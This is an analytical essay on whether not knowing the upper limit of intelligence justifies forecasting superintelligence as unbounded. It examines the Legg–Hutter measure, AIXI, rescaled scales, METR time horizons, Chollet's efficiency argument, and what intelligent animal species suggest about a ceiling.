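# Does not knowing the upper limit of intelligence justify forecasting superintelligence as unbounded?

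## The argument from an unknown limit to no limit

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of machine ability far above that of the best human minds, and above that of large groups of experts, at virtually every cognitive task. Researchers and AI companies forecast what such systems will be able to do, by what date and with what probability. These forecasts depend on how far machines can surpass human ability, which nobody knows. Some forecasters write as if there were no upper limit, while some sceptics write as if the limit were close to the level of the cleverest people. Both can cite the same lack of knowledge as their reason, which is grounds for being suspicious of both.

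*Can Intelligence Explode?*, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), cites a collection of more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Hutter defines it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition that he and Shane Legg had also put into mathematical form. It suits a discussion of forecasts because it concerns results across many kinds of task. A chess program that can only play chess has low intelligence by this definition, however well it plays.

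The mathematician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic definition of a superintelligent system in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Repeating this step would lead to what Good called an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

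Good compares a superintelligence with a single person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a much higher standard. It requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner. Each group is roughly the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, and has only the technology of 2010. The cut-off matters because better tools make people more capable, and without it the experts could meet any standard by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

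Good's definition and that of Genewein and colleagues both set a minimum. A machine that beat an entire research field and then never improved again would meet both. Forecasting unbounded superintelligence therefore requires a further claim about whether intelligence has an upper limit.

A ceiling is a level of capability that a system cannot pass, whatever the cause. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) pictures it as a horizontal line that the curve of rising capability cannot cross. The possible causes he lists range from the nature of reasoning to a shortage of training data. Different causes may set different ceilings, so a claim about "the" ceiling needs to specify which cause it means. For example, the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the best possible computer. An unbounded forecast places no ceiling on machine capability.

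### The argument and its mirror image

Written out in steps, the argument for unbounded forecasts goes like this:

1. Nobody knows the upper limit of intelligence.
2. Nothing anyone has observed places that limit near the best humans.
3. Where a limit is unknown, a forecaster should proceed as if there were none.
4. So forecasters should treat superintelligence as unbounded.

It is hard to dispute that nobody knows the upper limit of intelligence. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to optimal at achieving their goals, but says he cannot rule it out. Genewein and colleagues expect that predicting when and at what capability AI progress will level off will remain difficult and uncertain.

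The claim that nothing places the limit near us is more substantive, and its defenders mostly appeal to evolution. Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us* describes human ability as a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker", constrained during evolution by slow neurons and the need for a skull to fit through a birth canal. Hutter finds no good arguments that humans should be close to the top of even the biologically possible scale. A commenter in DragonGod's LessWrong thread *why do people think humans are stupid* adds that people built civilisations almost as soon, on an evolutionary timescale, as some of them were clever enough. On that view, we are about as stupid as a civilisation-building species can be. This is a decent reason to think our level is nothing special, but it doesn't show how high the limit is, because the least intelligence that will support a civilisation could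 still be close to the most that is possible.

The main objection, from the same thread, is that humans are universal learners who can grasp anything given enough time, paper and patience, and that once a mind is universal there is "nowhere higher to jump to". Another commenter asked at what IQ universality begins, and why ten points fewer would fall short of it while ten points more would only save time. Even if that question has a good answer, the objection applies only to what a person could eventually understand. A forecast is about what someone gets done by a given date, which depends on speed, memory and the capacity to work on many things at once.

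Genewein and colleagues think machine intelligence is unlikely to plateau at or near the human level, at least where many AI systems work together. They argue that software runs faster on better hardware, holds far more in working memory, and can be copied perfectly, along with its experience. These are reasons to expect intelligence above the human level, and they support that expectation better than a mere lack of evidence for a limit near us.

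Not knowing the upper limit of intelligence does not show that there is no limit, just as not knowing a lake's depth does not show that it is bottomless. In a more reasonable version of the argument, a forecaster who has no estimate of the limit leaves it out and extrapolates. This does no harm if the limit lies beyond the range the forecast covers. But assuming that it does is a claim about where the limit is, and the argument starts from the premise that nobody knows.

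The argument is weak because the same premise can be used to argue for the opposite conclusion. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) asks what evidence there is that the limit is not us: "Why can't we be at the maximum?" His question can be expanded into an argument that also starts from the premise that nobody knows the limit. It adds that nothing anyone has observed places the limit far above the best humans, since no one has met a mind far above them. If forecasters should assume that an unknown limit lies close to the highest level seen so far, it follows that human intelligence is near the top.

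Kelly raises this as a question, but his considered view is that intelligence has many dimensions, each of them finite, and that human minds occupy one corner of the space. He grants that calculators and search engines already exceed us along some dimensions, and that alone counts against the mirror argument. He also argues that intelligence must be finite because temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows. Cosmologists have not settled whether space is finite. Speed does have a limit, but light travels more than twenty million times faster than the fastest sprinter, so a limit on intelligence could likewise be far above the human level. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog reply to Kelly's essay, calls his arguments unconvincing and treats it as almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours.

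Both arguments start from not knowing the limit, but each adds a different rule for what to conclude from that. Without either rule, the ceiling could be anywhere from just above the best human to far higher. The novelist Hugh Howey, in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, expects computers to hit a limit, "but at some multiple beyond us". His example is chess, where, by his figures, the best programs have slowed down somewhere over 3,500 on the Elo rating scale while the best people seem stuck around 3,000. One game proves little about intelligence in general, but it shows that a limit need not be reassuring, since under the standard Elo formula a player rated 500 points higher is expected to score about 95 per cent of the available game points.

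### What "unbounded" can mean

Much of the quarrel comes from a word with at least three meanings.

Taken literally, an unbounded forecast is one in which capability goes to infinity. Hutter calls this an "intelligence singularity", meaning infinite intelligence in finite time, and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase to far beyond the human level. He expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Ord, who studies growth equations that do run to infinity, is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will actually happen; researchers typically expect the equations to stop matching reality before then. Even Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the word "singularity", found it hard to explain how one could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world" (quoted in Ord).

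Most serious proponents take the more modest position that intelligence has a ceiling, but one too high to affect the forecast. Hutter observes that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the planet into the best possible computer would produce a vastly different world, close enough to a true singularity for most purposes. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that superintelligences could have limitations, but points out that humans have many too and still far outclass chimpanzees. The case for danger therefore requires a large gap between superintelligence and humans, but not unbounded intelligence.

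How high a limit on intelligence must be before it stops mattering depends on the forecast. A limit slightly above the best bookkeeper's ability wouldn't prevent machines from taking over bookkeeping, but even an enormously higher one might prevent them from returning the climate to its pre-industrial state.

The third meaning, that the machine is all-knowing or all-powerful, is easy to miss because people seldom state it and may assume it without noticing. Ord observes that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes tacitly assume that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then predict what the resulting system would do by assuming, for example, omniscience or perfect rationality. He objects that an explosion might level off well below those limits, and that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn things and could lose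 a game to an opponent with a big enough advantage. Genewein and colleagues likewise insist that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". The shortcut is appealing because working out what a perfect agent would do is much easier than working out what a very good agent with unknown weaknesses would do.

A forecast about a disease shows how much these claims differ. Suppose someone predicts that AI will cure Alzheimer's disease by 2035. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that superintelligence arrives in 2030 and that the decisive clinical trial takes six years because the disease progresses slowly.

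If intelligence has a limit that is too high to matter, the machine may well pick the right drug at its first attempt in 2030. But the trial would still end in 2036, a year too late for the prediction to come true. A higher limit would not shorten the trial. Anyone defending the prediction would have to address the trial itself, such as whether an early blood marker could replace years of observation or whether doctors would use the drug before the results were in.

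If a forecaster assumes the machine is all-knowing and all-powerful, they can predict a cure in 2030 and treat the trial as a formality, because the machine would already know which drug works and could get it to every patient. This assumes that knowledge can come without experiments, an idea Kelly attacks as "thinkism". He argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the missing facts have to come from experiments on living things, which can go no faster than the cells involved. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence far more seriously than Kelly does, agree. They list real time among the fundamental limits on any such system, and say that even AI far beyond the human level might not be able to "cure" ageing.

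If capability goes to infinity in 2030, the date of the cure depends on which quantity is supposed to be infinite. A machine with infinite thinking speed would finish all its thinking in 2030 but would still have to wait for the clinical trial. If the infinite quantity is the ability to achieve goals in the world, the forecaster is again assuming an all-powerful machine. Ord makes the related point that a system with unlimited computing power might still fail to excel in fields where there is no clear way to score its answers.

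Critics and proponents often talk past each other for this reason. Kelly says that the idea of superhuman intelligence rests on an "essential belief that intelligence has an infinite scale", but he quotes nobody who holds that belief when he says this. He prints a reply from only one proponent, Kurzweil, who told him that AI climbs by levels and that each new level takes exponentially more complexity to reach, which is far from claiming infinity. Disproving infinite intelligence would do little to weaken the arguments of Good, Hutter, and Yudkowsky and Soares. But a forecaster who falls back on the high-ceiling view when challenged about infinity gives up any prediction that only an all-knowing machine could fulfil, including the 2030 cure.

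People who argue about where the ceiling might be tend to draw on three considerations. First, according to the forum post *Limits to Learning*, distantly related animals such as crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes have converged on similar limits of intelligence that only humans appear to have passed. This may point to a barrier, or it may just reflect the small sample. Second, humans are by most measures the most intelligent animals on Earth, and nobody knows of any mind above the best of them. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* raises the possibility that brains built from neurons face a physical limit, though such a limit need not hold for machines. The third consideration is a suspicion that clever people romanticise cleverness. Kelly remarks that "a lot of guys who like to think" believe thinking is a cure-all.

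## Whether a scale of intelligence can have a top

Some measures of intelligence have a maximum score because their designers built them that way, just as a percentage mark in an exam cannot exceed 100 however able the student is. Other measures have no maximum. The same machine can be near the top of one scale while its score on another keeps rising. So a claim that intelligence is bounded or unbounded may be partly a claim about the scale used to measure it.

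### The Legg–Hutter score

The best-known formal measure, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, turns Hutter's definition of intelligence into a number. In their setup, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. The reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Almost any task can be described this way. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The guesses are the actions and the money is the reward.

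The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\Upsilon$ (a capital upsilon) is the agent's "universal intelligence". The sum runs over every environment $\mu$ in $E$, the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program with a loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

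The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight given to each environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because equal weight can't be spread over infinitely many environments. They favour the simple ones by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Under this weighting, a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards so far would score higher than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because it makes some progress in almost every environment.

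The scale has a top by construction. No environment gives a total reward above 1, and the weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that on a close variant of the score, every agent scores strictly between 0 and 1. The set of environments includes a "hell" that gives no reward whatever the agent does, which keeps every score below 1, and a "heaven" that always gives the maximum reward, which keeps every score above 0.

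The agent with the highest score is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, weighted as in the formula. It then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted its observations. Before each action, it works through every possible future under every hypothesis and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. The Legg–Hutter score is an average of expected reward under the same starting weights, so an agent that maximises this average gets the top score more or less by definition.

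Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter say that even without that problem, calculating future rewards would be infeasible in practice. Genewein and colleagues add that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. In theory, though, ordinary computable agents can get as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter prove this with a lookup table that lists what AIXI would do up to some step. If the table is long enough, the rewards after it runs out hardly matter. Building such an agent would still require knowing what to write in the table. The scale therefore has a top that no machine can reach, but machines don't have to stop at any level below it.

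A machine near the top of the scale is also not necessarily the best at a particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that Google's self-driving car system would drive better than AIXI because it starts with a good deal of knowledge about our environment, although it would do worse at tasks unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues reply to this kind of comparison that AIXI should get the same training data as its rival. They concede that even then a more specialised algorithm may win on a particular set of tests, and that AIXI's guarantee holds only as the range of tasks broadens. So the highest possible average score across tasks does not cap performance at driving or chemistry, and a machine far below AIXI overall could still beat it at the task a forecast is about.

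The theory also doesn't establish how far below the top people are. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score especially high compared with some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human sense organs, but they say it is hard to know without experiments. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the score is awkward to turn into a practical test because it is computable only in the limit.

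### The choice of weights

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, or more strictly, on the choice of universal machine, a computer that can run any program given to it. This matters little for measuring complexity alone. A program written for one machine will run on another if you add an interpreter of fixed length, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most that length.

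Leike and Hutter show that no such reassurance is available for agents that act. In one of their example environments, the agent's first action leads either to maximum reward forever or to no reward forever. If the weighting gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on its first action, and its later actions make little difference. Leike and Hutter can push AIXI, which was built for the original weighting, to the bottom of the new scale by making whatever it does first the action that leads to no reward.

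Leike and Hutter also build AIXI on a bad machine. They pick any computable rule of behaviour and give most of the weight to an environment that is normal while the agent follows the rule but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. With these weights, AIXI follows the rule as long as it expects tolerable reward from doing so, and therefore never gathers the evidence that would show the threat is false. They use constructions like this to prove that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another, and that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum on some machine. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", a notable concession because Hutter co-invented the measure.

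One objection is that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory account of what a natural machine would be. An earlier attempt to define one failed mathematically, and requiring the machine to translate easily into some reference machine leaves open which reference machine to choose. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, note that theorists often treat the choice as irrelevant in the limit, but allow that it may matter in practice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the more basic objection that Occam's razor does not justify these particular weights, though it supports the effort to tie intelligence to performance in decision making across many environments.

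*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) argues that the behaviour of software depends on the hardware that interprets it, so a claim about the intelligence of a program on its own is relative to an interpreter. Bennett calls neglecting this "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. He instead treats the agent as part of its environment and defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples. On this account, intelligence has an upper bound, reached by a learner that adopts the least specific rule that fits its examples and whose embodiment gives it the richest vocabulary for stating such rules. Bennett says this bound is unattainable in practice because real systems have finite vocabularies. He concludes that general AI will be safer, but more limited, than people have theorised.

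That conclusion goes further than the proof. A bound on learning does not show how far below it people are, and a machine could fall well short of it and still be dangerous. Bennett's result also relies on its own weighting, since he assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He defends this by saying that the environment does not favor some goals over others. That may be true, but the tasks people want done are hardly a uniform sample.

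The scale still has a top despite these criticisms, because a weighted average of rewards that cannot exceed 1 has an upper limit whatever the weights. But the weights determine which agents come near that limit, so it is much less useful to a forecaster than it first appears.

### Solved games and stretched scales

Hutter asks the reader to imagine a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe. Programs can easily learn an optimal strategy by playing against themselves, and after that no amount of extra computing power will make them play more intelligently. Chess also has an optimal strategy in theory, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game and choose the move with the best guaranteed outcome. That search is too large to carry out in practice, so players can get closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build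 a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player, because Go has many more possible positions.

He then shows that a bounded score can be made unbounded simply by rescaling it. He assigns the perfect chess program an intelligence of $I = 1$ and supposes that programmers improve their best program steadily, so that its intelligence equals $t$ at time $t$, for $t$ less than 1. This score rises steadily toward 1. If the same programs are scored by $1/(1-I)$ instead, a program at 0.9 scores 10 and a program at 0.99 scores 100. The new score goes to infinity as $t$ approaches 1, even though every program plays exactly the same moves as before.

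The same thing happens with the share of tasks a system gets right. Common alternatives to the percentage are the odds, meaning the number of successes per failure, and the logarithm of the odds.

| Share correct | $1/(1-I)$ | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 100 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 999 to 1 | 6.9 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 9,999 to 1 | 9.2 |
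| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent is a gain of 0.9 percentage points, a tenfold gain, or a gain of 2.3 units, depending on the scale. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, because a program at $t + 0.001$ is only slightly more intelligent than one at $t$. But he also allows that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide who survives or holds power, as split seconds decide races.

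Which column matters depends on what the system is for. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes little difference on a single exam question. But suppose a project takes 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, and errors are independent. A system that gets 99 per cent of steps right will complete about one project in 23,000 without an error, while one that gets 99.9 per cent right will complete more than a third. Somebody who looked only at the percentage would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, even though the system had become much more useful for long projects.

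Chess players' Elo ratings are a log-odds scale. Ord explains that they are based on a measure of strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Elo is the logarithm of that strength, with some constants included to match an older ranking system. Under the standard constants, a program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78 per cent a year. Ord complains that papers describe progress in chess as merely linear, in contrast to other fields, when they could equally have called it exponential.

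Chess has a best strategy, but the Elo scale used to rate players has no maximum, unlike a percentage scale. A perfect player would still have a finite rating as long as weaker opponents sometimes drew. Whether a scale has a maximum therefore doesn't show whether the skill it measures has a limit.

### What it means for a measure to reach infinity

Ord calls two measures "similar" when growth without bound in either one implies growth without bound in the other. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, because if one passes every finite level then so does the other. Progress that is unbounded in Elo is therefore also unbounded in the underlying strength, though progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in strength. The percentage and $1/(1-I)$ are not similar, since the percentage stops at 100 while $1/(1-I)$ grows without bound, so switching between them changes whether progress counts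 as unbounded.

Ord describes such cases using a distinction from physics. The equations in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity was an artefact of the coordinates and vanished under a better choice. They call it a coordinate singularity. They call the infinity at the centre of the black hole an essential singularity, because it remains in every choice of coordinates.

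His example from engineering is the mean time between failures, or how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. If this goes to infinity on some date, the system has reached 100 per cent reliability, which is rare but not paradoxical. Hutter's stretched scale is closely related, because if $I$ is the share of tasks done correctly and errors are independent, then $1/(1-I)$ is the average number of tasks up to and including the first failure.

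One of the most widely used measures of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent, where length is measured by the time a skilled human would need. These horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. Ord points out that the time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. In the simplest case, where failures come at a constant rate, the 50 per cent horizon is about 0.69 times the mean time between failures, so if either goes to infinity, so does the other.

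Ord says that a system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's benchmark with perfect reliability and for any length of time. Those are routine professional tasks on a computer, and the system might still be worse than people at learning as it goes along, learning from few examples, or creative work. Other systems might still be far more capable even at the skills being tested, and solve much harder problems with much less computing power. The measure is also limited in practice, because the tasks only go up to 16 hours of human time and METR warns against estimates beyond that. A result near that limit is consistent both with abilities that have nearly levelled off and with abilities that are still growing quickly.

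A steeply rising time horizon is good evidence that AI systems can complete longer computer tasks, which matters a great deal for the economy and safety, but it is weak evidence about any ceiling on intelligence as a whole.

### Chollet's rounder ball

The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed a different reason why intelligence should have a top. In 2019, as Ord summarises it, he argued that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of capabilities efficiently. On this view, intelligence is measured as capability per unit of input, where the inputs might include training data, built-in knowledge and computing power. In March 2026 Chollet concluded from this that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an optimum. He compared raising it to making a ball rounder, which achieves little once the ball is nearly spherical.

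The idea that there is an optimum has some formal support. Genewein and colleagues say that the AIXI framework makes it possible to state the maximum data efficiency of any intelligent system. AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, which makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments. Prediction is also less sensitive to the choice of universal machine than the rest of the theory. According to Leike and Hutter, when an agent only predicts a sequence, switching machines changes the number of errors only by a constant. The choice can matter much more when the agent has to act and can avoid finding out that it is wrong.

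Comparing intelligence to the roundness of a ball doesn't show how close humans already are to the limit. Suppose a perfect learner would need half as many examples as the best human learners to master a subject. Would that limit keep machines close to the human level?

A limit on output per unit of input does not limit total output as long as the inputs can grow. Thermodynamics sets a maximum for how much work an engine can get from a unit of fuel, but engineers who are close to that maximum can still get more work by building a bigger engine, running several at once or burning more fuel. Ord makes the same distinction in his list of possible ceilings on intelligence. He observes that even with the best algorithms and hardware, a superintelligence that drew on the whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one confined to a single star.

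Inputs to machine intelligence can grow a lot. The advantages of software that Genewein and colleagues point to, such as speed, working memory and perfect copying, all increase with more computing power. Today's language models can read several books in seconds. Identical copies can also pool what they learn by sharing the changes training makes to them. If a hundred copies each worked ten times as fast as a person and pooled their results, they could gain a thousand person-years of experience in a year, in fields where experience can be gathered in parallel. That gain is much larger than the factor of two from perfect learning efficiency.

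Each of these advantages has limits, but they don't follow from the optimum in learning efficiency. Hutter treats speed as largely separate from intelligence, and says that players who reach an upper bound can differ only in speed and in the information available to them. He also expects diminishing returns from speed. An agent that thinks faster while its surroundings stay the same can think more about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can extract from a given amount of information. Extra copies help less if they all have the same blind spots, and Hutter sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. Knowledge is limited too, because some of it takes time to acquire.

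By Chollet's definition, speed, memory, copies and knowledge are not intelligence, and someone who adopts that definition can say that intelligence is bounded without contradicting Genewein and colleagues. But a forecast of what machines will achieve by a given date has to count all of these things. The optimum would constrain a narrower forecast, such as one of how few examples a machine will need to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game.

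### If intelligence is more than one quantity

All the scales so far depend on reducing intelligence to a single number. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel deny that anyone can do this without arbitrary choices. They accept that general intelligence means success at many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, much as Legg and Hutter define it, but they see no neutral way to classify and weight so many goals and environments. One formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, about as plausible, could give a very different result.

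Chilson and Schwitzgebel use examples to make fun of the idea that the human list of tasks is the natural one. A chess program cannot find its way to city hall, but people can't detect electrical fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, and they do badly in the deep sea or the Earth's crust. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others, with brilliant insights alongside errors that few people would make. They warn that an obvious blunder doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, nor does a high score on an IQ test show that it has any.

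The objection seriously weakens some forecasts. If there is no single quantity to plot on the vertical axis, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, then intelligence can't grow exponentially. A prediction that machines will be a thousand times more intelligent than people by some year has no clear meaning. Leike and Hutter started with a precise formula and reached much the same result, finding that its rankings depended on a choice of weights that nobody could justify as the natural one.

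In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence isn't a simple scalar quantity, that more hardware won't always produce a smarter AI, and that greater intelligence won't always bring greater power. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and that this didn't prevent a clear gap from opening between chimpanzees and humans.

This reply works if the range of tasks is limited. If one agent does better than another at every task on a list, it comes out ahead under any weighting of that list, so nobody needs to agree on the weights. But Leike and Hutter prove that if every computable environment counts, no agent is better than another across the board, because for any agent one can construct an environment that rewards exactly its choices and punishes its rival's. It therefore only makes sense to say that one mind outclasses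 another over some limited range of tasks. The usual definitions of superintelligence do limit the range, to cognitive tasks or to domains of human interest, and within that range it makes sense to claim that machines could far surpass us at virtually everything. A strange intelligence that stayed worse than people at many of those tasks would not qualify as superintelligent, however good it was at the others.

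"No ceiling" is harder to define when intelligence has many dimensions. It can't mean that every dimension is unbounded, because nobody can get better at tic-tac-toe than perfect play. It could mean that at least one dimension is unbounded, but that condition is too easy to meet. Pi has infinitely many digits, so a machine that recited more of them every year would meet it by improving without limit at something of almost no use.

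The supply of harder tasks may never run out. The environments in Legg and Hutter's set have no maximum complexity. Hutter says it is easy to design a game that would be too hard for a computer made from the whole accessible universe, and he thinks there may be no limit to how much richer the real world is than chess. Even if every task had a best possible solution, there could then always be another task at which a better machine would do better. This kind of progress would add almost nothing to the Legg–Hutter score, because an environment that takes 100 more bits to describe than another gets less than 10⁻³⁰ of its weight.

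Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by naming the ability they mean. The search for ever shorter proofs of a particular theorem has a limit, because some proof is the shortest. There is no mathematical limit to the search for new theorems, though machines might still run out of time, memory or reasons to continue.

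## What the few intelligent species on Earth can show about a limit

Some writers look to animals for evidence of how intelligent minds can become, which choosing a scale for intelligence does not show. Over more than half a billion years, evolution has produced several kinds of clever animal, but only humans build radio telescopes. If there were a limit not far above human intelligence, the pattern of intelligence across species might reveal it.

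### The sample

The usual list of animals with complex cognition has six groups: apes, whales and dolphins, elephants, crows and their relatives, parrots, and cephalopods (which include octopuses and cuttlefish). *Convergent evolution of complex brains and high intelligence* (Roth, 2015) also includes cichlid fish and several groups of insects. For estimating a limit, the relevant count is the number of times intelligence arose separately, because two species that inherited it from the same ancestor are one case.

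Cephalopods have the best claim to having evolved intelligence separately. Their lineage split from the vertebrates' more than 550 million years ago, according to *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and the perception of time. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* cites evidence that even the central nervous system evolved separately in the two lineages. A cuttlefish has no hippocampus, which mammals rely on to remember events, yet it can remember the setting in which it learned what a signal meant.

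It is harder to tell whether intelligence evolved separately in birds and mammals. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* notes that crows and parrots often do about as well as primates on the same tests, although their last common ancestor with us lived more than 300 million years ago. Birds also lack a neocortex, the six-layered outer part of the mammalian brain that neuroanatomists long thought necessary for advanced cognition. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports on a team that tracked developing brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos. The mature circuits of birds and mammals looked alike, but their cells formed at different times, in a different order and in different regions of the embryo, which favours separate origins. But birds and mammals probably inherited some of the parts from a common ancestor, including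 the neurons that quieten other neurons.

Apes, elephants and dolphins all inherited a neocortex, so they started with more in common. Even so, *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* argues that the cortex of whales and dolphins developed very differently from that of primates. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* says that a type of neuron that researchers have linked to complex social behaviour evolved independently in primates, whales, elephants and raccoons.

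So the sample has one case if we count only technological civilisations, three if we count mammals, birds and cephalopods once each, and six or more if we count every group on the list.

### Estimating a maximum from a few cases

Suppose a visitor knows that a bus company numbers its buses from 1 upwards, and the first bus to pass is number 60. The company must have at least 60 buses. It could have thousands, but then such a low number would be a fluke. If four buses pass and the highest number is still 60, a fleet of thousands becomes very hard to believe.

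The same reasoning works for any unknown maximum $M$, provided that values are equally likely to fall anywhere below it. Each value then has a probability density of $1/M$, so $k$ independent values have a density of $1/M^k$, as long as $M$ is no smaller than the largest value seen, $m$. The calculation also needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over $M$ held before seeing any values. A common choice is a prior proportional to $1/M$. It treats every doubling alike, so a maximum between 100 and 200 is as likely as one between 200 and 400. Multiplying the prior by the density gives something proportional to $1/M^{k+1}$. The chance that the maximum exceeds $t$ times the largest value seen is then

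$$P(M > tm) = \frac{\int_{tm}^{\infty} M^{-(k+1)}\,dM}{\int_{m}^{\infty} M^{-(k+1)}\,dM} = t^{-k}$$

| Values seen ($k$) | Chance that the maximum is over 2 times the largest seen | Chance that it is over 10 times | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | infinite |
| 2 | 25% | 1% | 2 times the largest seen |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0.01% | 1.33 times the largest seen |

The expected maximum is $k/(k-1)$ times the largest value seen, so it is infinite only when $k$ is 1. In that case, very large maxima are improbable but still large enough to make the expected value infinite, while the median maximum is twice the value seen.

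In this calculation, humans take the place of the highest bus number. If our civilisation is the only case, there is an even chance that the ceiling is more than twice our level, and a one in ten chance that it is more than ten times our level. If we are the highest of four independent cases, those chances fall to one in sixteen and one in ten thousand. Human abilities are the same in both calculations. The chances differ only because the second counts crows and octopuses as separate cases, and the only fact about them that enters the formula is that they scored lower than us.

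If the prior treats every value of $M$ as equally likely, rather than every doubling of $M$, the exponent drops by one, which has the same effect as removing one species from the sample. Two species then give the answers that one gave before, and one species gives no answer.

### Why species do not fit the formula

The formula assumes independent cases, but the six groups are only partly independent. Maria Tosches, who studies vertebrate brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that there are only so many ways to make an intelligent brain, at least within vertebrates. All six groups also think with neurons. Even octopus brains, which look very different from ours, use the same broad type of cell. If neurons limit intelligence, every animal is below that limit, and studying more animals would only help to locate it. The sample includes no minds made of anything else,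 so it provides no evidence about their limits.

Earth's few intelligent species are not a random sample. Researchers chose them from millions of species because they are clever. Humans had to be included, because a planet without a species at least that clever would have nobody to compile the list.

Researchers also have no agreed scale for comparing the intelligence of different species. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) argue that comparative psychologists cannot agree on what counts as evidence of a mental capacity in another species, and that they mostly look for capacities humans already have. As an example, they ask why crows are called feathered apes but humans are not called wingless crows. Clever animals may seem alike partly because the tests measure how much they resemble us.

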